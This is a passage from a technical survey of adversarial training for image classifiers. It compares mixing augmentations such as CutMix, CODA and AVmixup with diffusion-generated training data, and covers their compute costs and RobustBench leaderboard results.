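Networks trained with mixing alone often look robust under weak attacks, so the DeepMind team checked the CutMix networks for gradient masking. They recorded the accuracy of the WRN-70-16 after each stage of AutoAttack. PGD on the cross-entropy loss reduced it to 62.65%, and targeted PGD on the logit-based loss then reduced it to 60.07%. FAB and the gradient-free Square Attack found no further adversarial examples, so there was no sign of gradient masking.

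Accuracy also fell steadily as the perturbation budget rose from zero to 64/255. The loss was smooth around the two test images plotted, but this is little evidence about the other 9,998, and none of the attacks was designed to break this defence. Still, the different attacks gave very similar results, so the 60% figure is much better supported than the PGD-only scores for other mixing methods.

### Why CutMix did better than mixup

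Mixup seems to make adversarial training too difficult. In standard training, a large network can easily fit its training images, so harder samples help it generalise. In adversarial training, the images are already much harder to fit. The DeepMind team found that robust accuracy with mixup fell steadily as α increased, and that with weight averaging the best value of α was 0.2, which leaves most samples close to an original image. But when α was close to zero, the network overfitted again.

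The size of the change to an image can't be the whole explanation. CutMix changes an image far more than mixup does at α = 0.2, and it worked best with large patches (20 pixels wide on 32 × 32 images). The team suggest that the type of change matters. Mixup superimposes two whole images, which damages fine details, such as edges and textures, that an adversarially trained network may depend on. CutMix leaves those details intact within each region.

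They tested this idea on the individual transformations in RandAugment. Inverting the colours lowered robust accuracy by 5 to 7 points compared with the median transformation, and strongly reducing the number of colour levels lowered it by about 4. When they removed these two transformations and a related one, robust accuracy rose from 55.5% to 56.5%. Combining the remaining transformations with CutMix raised it to 58.1%, against 57.5% for CutMix alone. These results support the idea only indirectly, because inverting the colours also makes an image look unlike anything in the test set.

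With weight averaging, Cutout and CutMix both clearly outperformed mixup, even though Cutout never combines two classes. This complicates any explanation based on samples between classes, and suggests that hiding part of each image may account for a good share of CutMix's gain. The pasted patch and the divided label probably contribute as well, since networks trained with Cutout still overfitted after the learning rate fell and those trained with CutMix didn't.

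## Synthetic samples placed near the boundary

Random mixing does not use the location of the current model's decision boundary, even when combined with adversarial training. A mixed image may land deep inside one class, where the network already resists every attack within the perturbation budget. Other methods place samples near the boundary by choosing which images to mix or by moving images towards it. One theoretical result instead favours samples from classes that lie further apart.

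### CODA

*Decision Boundary-aware Data Augmentation for Adversarial Training* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proposes CODA, which mixes only images whose predicted label an attack could still change in the previous epoch. CODA appears to be a later version of the method in *Guided Interpolation for Adversarial Training* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which has an almost identical abstract. The details and results below come from the 2021 paper.

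Chen and colleagues call an image attackable if PGD's perturbed version of it fools the current network, and guarded if it doesn't. One epoch goes as follows:

1. Pair up random images from the previous epoch's attackable set. Average each pair, and their labels, with λ fixed at 0.5.
2. For each batch, take 64 original images and 64 of these blends.
3. Run ten-step PGD on all 128, with a budget of 8/255.
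4. Add every original image that PGD flipped to the attackable set for the next epoch.
5. Update the network on the 128 perturbed samples, using soft labels for the blends.

Finding the attackable images takes no extra computation, because adversarial training already runs PGD on the originals. The trainer blends images first and then attacks the blends. In most experiments, the trainer leaves the blends out for the first 30 of 60 epochs, when many original images are still attackable.

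The supply of attackable training images shrinks quickly once the learning rate falls, and robust test accuracy starts to decline at about the same time. Chen and colleagues conclude that training needs more attackable data. But the share of attackable training images is 100% minus robust training accuracy, so the two trends together describe robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy rises on the training set and falls on the test set. They don't show that the shortage of attackable images causes the decline.

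About 90% of the blends made from attackable images were themselves attackable, while the share for random mixup was much lower and fell during training. A blend counts as attackable only if the attack makes the network predict a class that belongs to neither parent, so the 90% figure shows that these blends are easy to push into a third class. If PGD turns a cat-dog blend from cat to dog, the blend counts as guarded, although it lies close to the boundary between cats and dogs.

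### The case against linear behaviour

Mixup makes a network's confidence change gradually between two images. Chen and colleagues accept that this helps standard training, but argue that it hinders adversarial training, which requires the same prediction everywhere within ε of an image. They argue that a robust network should keep its prediction constant around each class and change it abruptly in between. In their plots for aeroplanes and trucks, the prediction changes abruptly after ordinary adversarial training and gradually after adversarial training with mixup.

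The method fixes the mixing weight λ at 0.5 so that each line between two images has a soft label only at its midpoint, and the network can stay confident along the rest of the line.

The argument is incomplete because mixup's gradual labels also put the change of class at the midpoint of the line between two images, so they don't bring the boundary closer to either one. Yang and colleagues consider a gradual change an advantage because it makes the boundary thicker. Gradual labels might still do harm if they leave the correct class only slightly ahead over a long stretch of the line, where small errors in the network's fit could change the prediction.

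Under 20-step PGD, a fixed weight of λ = 0.5 gave higher robust accuracy than drawing λ from a uniform or a Beta(0.3, 0.3) distribution. This seems to contradict the results of the Mayachitra and DeepMind teams, who did better with blends close to an original image. But half of each batch here consists of unmixed images, so the network still trains on many such samples.

### CODA's results

The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. All columns except the last show results from the best point in training. Chen and colleagues ran AutoAttack themselves but did not run an attack designed for this defence.

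| Network and training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini-Wagner | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, final epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 81.72 | 51.05 | 49.86 | 47.25 | 43.28 |
| ResNet-18, guided mixing | 81.59 | 53.57 | 50.07 | 47.91 | 45.59 |
| WRN-32-10, adversarial training | 86.73 | 53.66 | 53.66 | 50.96 | 45.82 |
| WRN-32-10, guided mixing | 86.49 | 55.92 | 53.99 | 51.92 | 46.70 |

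Guided mixing gained more than 2 points under PGD but less than 1 under AutoAttack. On the ResNet-18, the gain under AutoAttack was 2.3 points in the final epoch, so part of the benefit comes from slower robust overfitting. With the TRADES loss, the gain was also larger at the end of training (3.0 points) than at the best checkpoint (0.8 points).

The method also works with GAIRAT, a form of adversarial training that gives more weight to images near the boundary. Accuracy rose from 56.69% to 64.97% under PGD, but only from 42.26% to 44.84% under AutoAttack. The resulting 20-point gap between the two attacks suggests that most of the extra robustness under PGD was not real. With a faster form of adversarial training, guided mixing lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 43.70% to 41.91%.

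The same paper reports that Chen and colleagues' wide network, trained with the earlier Interpolated Adversarial Training method, had 50.85% accuracy under PGD but only 11.51% under AutoAttack.

*Towards Adversarially Robust Continual Learning* (2023) applies a similar idea to networks that learn one task after another. It mixes samples that the network misclassified in the previous iteration to preserve the boundary learned on older tasks. It also objects to mixup, which it says disrupts the constant predictions that adversarial training produces around each image.

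### Adversarial Vertex Mixup

Adversarial Vertex Mixup (AVmixup) places samples along the direction of an attack instead of between two training images. Lee, Lee and Yoon (2020), in *Adversarial Vertex Mixup*, first run PGD on an image x to find a perturbation δ. They then extend the perturbation by a factor γ to a point they call the adversarial vertex, x + γδ. The training sample is a random point on the line from x to the vertex:

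x̂ = αx + (1 − α)(x + γδ)
ŷ = α·φ(y, λ₁) + (1 − α)·φ(y, λ₂)

Here α is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and φ(y, λ) is a label that gives weight λ to the correct class and divides the rest equally among the others. The main settings are γ = 2, λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.1. With ten classes, the label at the vertex therefore gives each class 10%. The original adversarial example lies halfway along the line, and its label gives 55% to the correct class and 5% to each of the others. On average, half of the samples lie between this example and the vertex.

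AVmixup never checks whether this line crosses the decision boundary, and its labels give no extra weight to the class the attack moves the image towards. It is therefore closer to label smoothing that increases with the size of the perturbation than to mixing two classes.

Lee and colleagues justify the soft labels with a simple statistical model in which one feature predicts the class reliably and many others predict it weakly. In a small training set, some of the weak features look reliable by chance. Adversarial training then relies on these features and gives the other weak ones zero weight, although a positive weight would work better on new data. Lee and colleagues argue that soft labels keep the weights from falling to zero.

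The table gives percentage accuracy at 8/255 for WRN-34-10. The last two columns both show accuracy under 20-step attacks, but the Carlini-Wagner attack uses a loss based on logits.

| Dataset and training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 86.88 | 62.68 | 46.34 | 47.35 |
| CIFAR-10, with label smoothing | 87.28 | 66.09 | 50.87 | 50.60 |
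| CIFAR-10, AVmixup | 93.24 | 78.25 | 58.23 | 53.63 |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 61.29 | 46.04 | 25.17 | 22.98 |
| CIFAR-100, with label smoothing | 62.10 | 52.33 | 28.81 | 26.15 |
| CIFAR-100, AVmixup | 74.81 | 62.76 | 38.49 | 23.46 |

Clean accuracy rose by 6 points on CIFAR-10 and almost 14 on CIFAR-100. The gain in robustness depended heavily on the attack. On CIFAR-100, it was 13 points under PGD but only half a point under the Carlini-Wagner attack, where plain label smoothing did better.

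Lee and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest that interpolation makes a network fit the features it is trained on very closely, so it may not withstand other types of attack. Another possible explanation is that soft labels make the cross-entropy loss a poor guide for PGD, as they can in networks trained with mixup.

To address the problem, they combined AVmixup with Feature Scatter, an adversarial training method that takes the relationships between samples into account. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network had 82.31% accuracy under PGD and 71.88% under the Carlini-Wagner attack. However, lowering λ₂ from 0.7 to 0.3 reduced accuracy under PGD to 57.67%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was slightly higher under FGSM (78.92%) than on clean images (78.62%), which is a strong sign that the classifier's gradient points in the wrong direction for an attack.

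The ordinary version is also sensitive to the choice of γ. With γ = 1, the adversarial example itself becomes the vertex and gets the uniform label, so training does not teach the network to classify it correctly. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell to 7.43%. For γ = 2 with the same label settings, the paper reports 53.19% in this comparison but 62.67% in its main results, and does not explain the difference.

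Lee and colleagues did not run AutoAttack or an adaptive attack. They found that adversarial examples transferred from other networks were less effective than direct attacks, and took this as evidence against gradient masking. But a direct attack can be stronger than a transfer attack and still miss many adversarial examples.

### Moving samples in latent space

Another group of methods works on an image's latent features, the internal values a network uses to represent it, and then turns the changed features back into an image. Zhou, Tsang and Yin (2022), in *LADDER*, criticise AVmixup because interpolating pixels may produce images with little meaning. Their own method has four steps:

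1. Take the inputs to the last layer of a trained classifier as the latent features of each image.
2. Fit a support vector machine to the features of two classes. Its weights give the direction at right angles to the boundary.
3. Move an image's features along this direction, into the area around the boundary. A set of learned weights controls how much each feature changes.
4. Use a generator network to turn the new features into an image, and train the classifier on it.

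For example, suppose an image has the features (2, 1), and the boundary passes through the origin at right angles to the vector (0.6, 0.8). The features are 2 units from the boundary. If we ignore the learned weights, moving the features 1.8 units towards the boundary gives (0.92, −0.44), which is 0.2 units away from it.

A linear boundary is a reasonable choice for these features. Zhou and colleagues cite a proof that a network's last layer approaches the solution of a support vector machine as the network's cross-entropy loss approaches zero. But the generated image may differ from the original by much more than 8/255, in which case the network isn't training on the small perturbations an attacker would use.

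*Latent Adversarial Defence with Boundary-guided Generation* (2019), an earlier method of the same kind, fitted its support vector machine to features from the test set, so information from the test images could have influenced training and inflated the results.

Zhou and colleagues focus on black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows neither the network's structure nor its parameters. They report a better balance between clean accuracy and robustness than competing methods on four image datasets. Black-box attacks are a much weaker test than white-box attacks, as the transfer results for noisy mixup showed.

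LarepMixup, from *Boost Off/On-Manifold Adversarial Robustness for Deep Learning with Latent Representation Mixup* (2023), mixes the latent representations of training images. It either takes a weighted average, like mixup, or uses a binary mask to take some values from one representation and the rest from another, as CutMix does with pixels. The classifier then trains on the resulting images with soft labels. Mixing representations should make more realistic images than averaging pixels, but it doesn't by itself put those images near the current boundary.

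LarepMixup is meant to resist both ordinary perturbations and on-manifold attacks, which change an image's latent representation so that the result still looks like a natural image. The paper claims only that its robustness is competitive with that of other mixup methods. It is unclear whether anyone has tested either LADDER or LarepMixup against AutoAttack or an adaptive attack.

A generative model can also produce samples near the boundary directly. *On-manifold Adversarial Data Augmentation Improves Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) searches the model's latent space for an image to which a classifier would give a 50% probability for each of two classes. The search starts from an image of one class and ends with one that has features of both.

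This approach can also help with manifold intrusion. A blend of a handwritten 5 and a handwritten 2 looked like an 8, and the paper's encoder, which converts images into latent features, placed it among the 8s. A label based on those features would therefore include 8. The method is designed to make a network's confidence match its accuracy, so success at that is little evidence that it defends against attacks.

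### AdvMix and the "none of the above" class

AdvMix, from Andrianopoulos's (2023) master's thesis *Exploring Neural Network Defenses with Adversarial Mixup*, is designed to detect adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. It adds a "none of the above" class to the classifier to cover the space where adversarial examples lie. The extra class is an idea from PadNet, an earlier detection method. Noisy mixup also has an extra class, but uses it for images of pure noise.

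A one-input classifier shows how this could work. Suppose it predicts class A for inputs below 0.45, "none of the above" from 0.45 to 0.65, and class B above 0.65. An attacker who starts at 0.3 with a budget of 0.25 can reach only 0.55, so the classifier detects the attack. With a budget of 0.4, the attacker can reach 0.7 and pass as class B. The classifier would also reject an unmodified class A input at 0.5.

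For images, the extra class would have to separate the other classes in every direction, because an attacker can search for a direction it leaves open. Samples between classes cover only a few of these directions.

In his thesis, Andrianopoulos trained nine models on CIFAR-10 with various kinds of augmentation. He reports that clean accuracy rose from 91% to 95% and that, in many cases, the models were no longer vulnerable to some popular attacks. He also claims that AdvMix can detect adversarial examples regardless of how the attacker made them.

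The evaluation doesn't support such a broad claim. Andrianopoulos describes it as a brute-force approach that tries many existing attacks with 10, 100 and 1,000 iterations. An adaptive attack would instead search for an input where a wrong class has a higher logit than both the correct class and "none of the above". Even AutoAttack would need changes, because it normally counts any wrong prediction as a success, including "none of the above", so it could stop at an input that the defence had already detected.

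### Contrastive-guided diffusion

All these methods assume that samples near or beyond the boundary are the most useful. *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process* (Ouyang, Xie and Cheng, 2023) instead finds, in a theoretical model, that synthetic training samples are more useful when the two classes they come from are better separated.

The two real classes are Gaussian clusters centred at μ and −μ, with d dimensions and the same spread σ. The synthetic clusters have the same spread but are centred at cμ and −cμ, so they are further apart than the real ones if c is greater than 1. Training has three steps:

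1. Average n real samples, after reversing the sign of those from the second class. The result is the weight vector of a first linear classifier.
2. Use this classifier to label ñ synthetic samples.
3. Average the real and synthetic samples together in the same way to get the final classifier.

Under certain conditions on μ, σ, ε and the dimension, the expected robust error is at most 0.1% if

ñ ≥ (288n/c) · ε² · √(d/n)

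Doubling c therefore halves the number of synthetic samples that the theorem shows to be sufficient, though fewer might also be enough. For example, if ε = 0.25 and d/n = 10,000, and these values satisfy the theorem's conditions, the formula gives 1,800 synthetic samples per real one at c = 1 and 900 at c = 2.

Simulation results are consistent with this. At the smaller of two sample sizes, robust accuracy was 46% for c = 0.5, 66% for c = 1 and 76% for c = 1.5. At the larger size, it was 78%, 82% and 83%, so separation mattered less with more data.

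The best direction for the synthetic centres also depends on the attack. Ouyang and colleagues show that, for robust accuracy, the centres should lie along μ − ε·1, where 1 is a vector of ones. If μ = (1, 0.3) and ε = 0.25, this direction is (0.75, 0.05). The second feature becomes almost useless because the attacker can nearly cancel it.

To apply the idea to images, the method changes how a diffusion model generates them. The model starts with random noise and removes it in steps. At each step, the method adds the gradient of a contrastive loss, which draws selected pairs of images together in feature space and pushes others apart. The generated images are then used in adversarial training.

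The table gives percentage accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, for a WRN-28-10 and two ordinary diffusion methods, DDIM and DDPM. Ouyang and colleagues ran these tests themselves and averaged three runs.

| Generated images | DDIM | DDIM, guided | DDPM | DDPM, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 56.29 | 56.60 | 56.30 | 56.18 |
| 200,000 | 57.83 | 58.24 | 58.28 | 58.62 |
| 1 million | 59.85 | 59.99 | 59.03 | 59.74 |

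Without generated images, accuracy was 50.42%, so most of the improvement comes from adding images of any kind. Guidance changed accuracy by −0.1 to +0.7 points. The final classifier is an ordinary network, and the test did not include an attack designed for this training method.

### Do the two findings conflict?

Ouyang and colleagues study which distribution to draw synthetic images from, before any attack is run, while CODA selects images by how the current network responds to an attack. A trainer could combine the two by generating well-separated images, running PGD on all of them, and mixing those whose predicted class PGD changed.

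The labels also come from different sources. CODA starts with real images whose labels people have checked, whereas in the diffusion model's theory a classifier has to label the synthetic samples, and it makes more errors near the boundary. Even the best classifier mislabels 16% of samples if each class centre is one standard deviation from the boundary, and 2.3% if the distance is two standard deviations. Part of the benefit of separation may therefore come from more reliable labels.

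The theorem's classifier learns by averaging, so a sample ten times as far from the boundary has ten times as much influence on the weights. Training a network with cross-entropy does nearly the opposite, because the size of each update depends on the remaining error. With two classes, this error is 27% when the correct class scores 1 point higher than the other, but only 0.005% when it scores 10 points higher. A network would therefore learn almost nothing from a distant sample unless an attack moved it closer to the boundary.

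*Provable Benefit of Mixup for Finding Optimal Decision Boundaries* (Oh and Yun, 2023) studies linear classifiers trained by minimising a loss. It finds that without mixing, the number of samples needed to approach the best boundary grows exponentially as the classes become more separable. Mixup greatly reduces this number. The result concerns the best boundary for clean accuracy.

Researchers disagree more directly about how adversarial training should treat real images near the boundary. According to Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) in *Robust Alignment*, GAIRAT and a similar method give these images more weight, while three others, including MMA, give them less weight or smaller perturbations. Chen and colleagues cite MMA for the nearly opposite view that data near the boundary matter more for robustness.

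Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. They defined boundary samples as correctly classified images that an attack could make the network misclassify with a perturbation budget of only 0.8/255. Reducing or removing the perturbations on these images during training barely changed the network's robustness, and a suitable reduction improved accuracy on clean images. Doing the same to the other images made the network much less robust.

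This doesn't refute CODA, because an image with a margin of 4/255 is attackable by Chen and colleagues' definition but isn't a boundary sample by Wang and colleagues'. The boundary samples are also probably a much smaller group, so changing them would have less effect anyway. Both results would fit if the most useful images were those with moderate margins, which a full-strength attack can flip but a very weak one can't.

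The two groups do disagree about linear behaviour. Wang and colleagues want a network's internal features to change in proportion to a perturbation, as long as the predicted class stays the same. To encourage this, they attack two altered versions of the same image and blend the results. They train the network so that its prediction for the blend matches the corresponding blend of its predictions for the two unattacked versions. They report a better balance between clean accuracy and robustness than 14 earlier methods. But each blend combines versions of a single image, so the result doesn't show that linear behaviour between classes would help.

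## What the extra data costs and what generated images add

Adversarial training on millions of images from diffusion models takes far more computation than mixing does, but has raised robust accuracy much further. Each generated image belongs to a single class, so the gain doesn't come from samples between classes.

### Counting passes through the network

Training compute can be measured in forward-and-backward passes per batch. In each pass, the network computes its predictions and then the gradient of the loss. Standard training needs one pass, and so does mixup, because the network processes only the blended images. Adversarial training with K attack steps needs K + 1, one for each step and one to update the parameters. Interpolated Adversarial Training needs K + 2, because it computes the final loss on blends of clean images as well as blends of adversarial ones.

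This count overstates the compute that attack steps need. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measure compute in forward passes instead. An ordinary training step uses the compute of about three forward passes, one for the predictions and two for the gradients. An attack step uses only two, because it needs the gradient for the image but not for the parameters. The last two columns of the table apply these figures to seven attack steps.

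| Training | Passes per batch | Passes at K = 7 | Cost in forward passes | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Mixup | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Adversarial | K + 1 | 8 | 17 | 5.7 |
| Interpolated Adversarial | K + 2 | 9 | 20 | 6.7 |

The extra pass in the last row comes from training on clean images, not from the mixing. Lamb and colleagues' unmixed baseline also trained on clean images, so it took the same amount of compute. Bartoldson and colleagues count 27 forward passes for training with ten attack steps and the TRADES loss, which is nine times the compute of standard training.

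Mixing can also require a longer schedule. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, the first version of the DeepMind team's work, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) reduced the learning rate two-thirds of the way through training. Robust accuracy peaked soon afterwards with random crops, but kept rising until the end with CutMix and weight averaging. Running the full schedule takes about 1.5 times as much compute as stopping at the peak, which raises the relative compute at seven attack steps from 5.7 to about 8.5.

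### Why trainers make blends as they go

CIFAR-10's ten classes form 45 pairs. Each class has 5,000 training images, so each pair of classes gives 25 million pairs of images, or 1.125 billion in total. Storing one blend of each pair of images, at only one value of λ, would take about 3.5 terabytes at one byte per colour value, compared with 0.15 gigabytes for the original training set. A run of 200 epochs uses 10 million blends, so nearly all of the stored ones would never be used.

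Blending two images takes about 9,000 arithmetic operations: two multiplications and an addition for each of 3,072 values. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) puts a forward pass through a WRN-70-16 at about 39 billion. Trainers therefore blend each batch as needed and then discard it.

Generated images take more compute to make, so they are worth storing. The diffusion model has to be trained first, and each image then takes about 20 sampling steps. A set of 50 million images therefore takes about a billion steps to generate, and it fills about 150 gigabytes uncompressed. Other researchers can reuse a fixed set, as Wu and colleagues did. Images generated to lie near a classifier's current decision boundary are harder to reuse, because each classifier has a different boundary.

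### The cost of tuning

A trainer also has to choose α. Its best value in adversarial training ranged from 0.2 for the DeepMind team to 1.4 for Rice and colleagues. Each value requires its own training run, and trying five values with seven-step adversarial training takes as much computation as 28 standard runs.

The share of images to augment is another setting. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues tested ten shares with three runs each, or 30 runs for one method on one dataset. Testing five values of α with each of ten shares would take 50 runs, without any repeats to measure chance variation. With adversarial training, those 50 runs would use about as much compute as 280 standard runs.

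The extra data may also lower accuracy on clean images, as noisy mixup and adversarial training do. Adding generated images to adversarial training recovers most of the lost accuracy.

### Images from diffusion models

*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the generated images used in earlier work with images from a newer diffusion model, EDM. For CIFAR-10, the model was trained only on the dataset's own training images. It generates each image for a requested class, and that class serves as the image's label.

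Their largest CIFAR-10 network, a WRN-70-16, trained on 50 million generated images, a thousand times the size of the original training set. It reached 93.25% clean accuracy and 70.69% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The same type of network had reached 60.07% robust accuracy with CutMix and weight averaging but no generated images. On CIFAR-100, with 50 million generated images, clean accuracy was 75.22% and robust accuracy 42.67%.

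Wang and colleagues kept an epoch at 50,000 images when they added generated ones. In their largest runs, each epoch had 40,000 generated images and 10,000 real ones. The added computation comes from training for 2,000 epochs, which they did on eight A100 graphics processors. This takes 90 times as much computation as 200 epochs of mixup on the same network, because there are ten times as many epochs and each step takes nine times as much computation. The total is about 2 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, according to a formula that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to their own runs.

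Wang and colleagues also varied the number of generated images, using a smaller network, WRN-28-10, trained for 400 epochs. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Generated images | Best checkpoint | Final epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37 | 45.29 |
| 50,000 | 55.71 | 48.85 |
| 100,000 | 58.85 | 53.42 |
| 200,000 | 59.91 | 59.11 |
| 500,000 | 62.76 | 62.77 |
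| 1 million | 63.35 | 63.50 |
| 5 million | 64.05 | 64.05 |
| 50 million | 64.53 | 64.51 |

Robust overfitting lowered the network's robust accuracy by 9 points when it trained without generated images, and no longer occurred with 500,000 of them. Adding more helped little, but this experiment couldn't show the full value of the largest set, because the network trained on at most 16 million of its 50 million images in 400 epochs.

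Longer training makes better use of the generated images. With 20 million of them, training for 2,400 epochs instead of 400 raised robust accuracy from 63.7% to 67.3%. Without them, training for 800 epochs instead of 400 lowered the best robust accuracy from 54.6% to 53.1%. The full gain therefore depends on both the extra images and the extra computation.

Image quality also matters. Researchers usually measure it by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when the generated images as a group are more like the real ones. With one million images, robust accuracy rose from 57.8% at an FID of 35.5 to 62.8% at 2.5 and 63.4% at 1.8, the best FID. An earlier WRN-70-16, trained for the same number of epochs on 100 million images from an older diffusion model, reached 66.11%, less than Wang and colleagues' network achieved with half as many images. Part of that difference may come from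 the labels, since the older model generated images without a requested class and a classifier had to label them.

With enough generated images, including the real ones in training hardly improves accuracy under attack. Wu and colleagues varied the mix of real and generated images used to train a vision transformer, a network that compares patches of an image with one another. Its accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack was 56.9% with real images only, 73.8% with 90% generated images and 73.6% with generated images only. Training on generated images alone still depends indirectly on the real photographs, because the diffusion model learned from them.

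### Whether CutMix and mixup still help

CutMix adds little when the training data already includes generated images. Rebuffi and colleagues reached 63.58% on CIFAR-10 with generated images from the older diffusion model, and 64.20% when they also used CutMix. This is a gain of 0.6 points, compared with about 3 points when they used CutMix without generated images.

Wang and colleagues found that CutMix slightly lowered robust accuracy. With one million images generated by EDM, their WRN-28-10 reached 62.81% with CutMix and 63.35% with ordinary crops and flips. The difference is probably more than chance, because five runs with crops and flips had a standard deviation of only 0.12 points. Cutout (63.30%) and RandAugment (63.12%) didn't help either. They left CutMix out of their main models.

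The likely reason is that CutMix and generated images both prevent robust overfitting, and half a million generated images do so without CutMix. The two CutMix results may have opposite signs because the teams used different networks, images of different quality or different implementations of CutMix.

Wang and colleagues didn't test mixup. When the DeepMind team compared the two methods without generated images, mixup gained less than CutMix, so there is little reason to expect more from it with generated images.

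Soft labels still helped slightly. Label smoothing of 0.1 raised the WRN-28-10's robust accuracy from 62.83% to 63.35%. This gain holds under AutoAttack, unlike much of the benefit that soft labels appear to give under FGSM.

### The public leaderboard

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack and lowers a model's score if a stronger attack succeeds. It excludes defences that rely on randomness at prediction time. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the top five entries for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 as of April 2026. The second entry applies MeanSparse, which changes a network's features after training, to the first-place network. The fourth entry uses a modified wide ResNet.

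| Model | Generated images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues, WRN-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| MeanSparse, on the same network | 300 million | 93.60 | 73.10 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, WRN-82-8 | 300 million | 93.11 | 71.59 |
| Modified WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 93.27 | 71.07 |
| Wang and colleagues, WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25 | 70.69 |

The top ten entries on the leaderboard all use at least 20 million generated images. The best listed model trained without generated or extra real images ranks 38th, with 58.09%. The CutMix network with 60.07% isn't listed, but would rank 33rd and lead the models that use only the original training set. The highest-ranked entries also have high clean accuracy, within about two points of the 94.78% listed for a network with standard training.

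MeanSparse shows why the leaderboard doesn't rely on AutoAttack alone. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first. An attack that used an approximate gradient for the operation MeanSparse adds lowered this to 73.10%, below the unmodified network's score. Feature Scatter, which Lee and colleagues combined with AVmixup, scores only 36.64% on the leaderboard by itself.

In April 2026, RobustBench still listed Wang and colleagues' network first for CIFAR-100. A newer attack had lowered its score by 0.01 points to 42.66%.

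Wu and colleagues report higher accuracy on both datasets than any listed model. Their larger vision transformer, trained with Wang and colleagues' images, reached 74.97% on CIFAR-10 and 44.07% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. The CIFAR-10 network trained for 10,000 epochs, which at the speed they give is about 43 hours on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips, if an epoch is again 50,000 images. Their smaller transformer needed under 3 hours for 2,000 epochs and reached 71.31%.

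### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson and colleagues trained more than 200 networks to predict how robust accuracy depends on network size, the number of images and their quality. They concluded that Wang and colleagues' network was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. With the same amount of computation, a network less than a third of the size, trained on more images, reached 71.59% robust accuracy. Their best network took more than 10²¹ operations to train, at least five times as many as Wang and colleagues', for a gain of 3 points.

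Their formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off at about 90% even with unlimited computation and perfect generated images. To see why, three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 adversarial images that had fooled the best network. They judged that 727 of these no longer clearly showed the labelled class. For example, AutoAttack had changed an image of a horse so much that people disagreed with the label "horse". Without those 727 images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49%.

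If people also recognised all the images that the network classified correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. This comparison is rough, because there were only three people, all from the research team, and the attack had targeted the network, not them. But it suggests that a budget of 8/255 is large enough to make some CIFAR-10 labels wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching the human level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network used.

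### ImageNet and diffusion representations

Generated images were slower to help on ImageNet, where real training images are plentiful. In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) increased both the amount of synthetic data and the size of the network. The loss began to oscillate during training, which led to overfitting, and they developed ways to reduce this. Their method reached 71.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, presumably at the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) had reported 71.0% for a billion-parameter network trained on a billion images.

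Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, use the diffusion model's internal features as well as its images. They add a little noise to each training image, run it through the frozen diffusion model and record the values in one of the model's middle layers. The classifier processes the adversarial version of the same image. A small extra network converts the classifier's features into the diffusion model's format, and an added term in the loss rewards similarity between the two. The classifier doesn't need the diffusion model at test time.

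The table gives percentage accuracy under AutoAttack, at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 networks are wide ResNets, except for the vision transformer in the fourth row. ConvNeXt-B is a modern convolutional network.

| Dataset, network and generated images | Without diffusion features | With diffusion features |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10, none | 55.27 | 57.71 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10, 1 million | 63.35 | 64.09 |
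| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10, 20 million | 67.31 | 67.86 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/2, 50 million | 71.31 | 72.03 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B, none | 49.40 | 51.77 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B, 4 million | 54.34 | 56.42 |

The features helped in every row, and clean accuracy rose as well. On CIFAR-10, the gain from the features fell from 2.4 points without generated images to less than 1 point with them, so the features and the images provide partly overlapping information. On ImageNet, the gain stayed above 2 points. Four million generated images alone added about 5 points to the ConvNeXt-B.

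The benefit seems to depend on what the diffusion model learned. When Huang and colleagues replaced it with a similar network that had learned to classify noisy images, robust accuracy with one million generated images fell from 64.09% to 62.62%, below the score without added features. They also doubt that image quality is the main reason generated images help, and point to earlier evidence that such images are easier to classify than real ones.

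### Whether generated images resemble the test set

Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RobustBench*, argue that these scores may overstate how robust the models are. A generator that produces millions of images will produce some that are very similar to test images. A network that trains on them is then practising on near-copies of the test, even though no one has leaked the test set. Pan and colleagues give three pieces of evidence:

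- Synthetic datasets are significantly more similar to the test set than the original training images are, as measured by the images' features.
- The test images that benefit most from synthetic data are those with the closest synthetic matches.
- Training on a small fraction of the synthetic images, such as the 1% most similar to the test set, can give robustness comparable to training on all of them.

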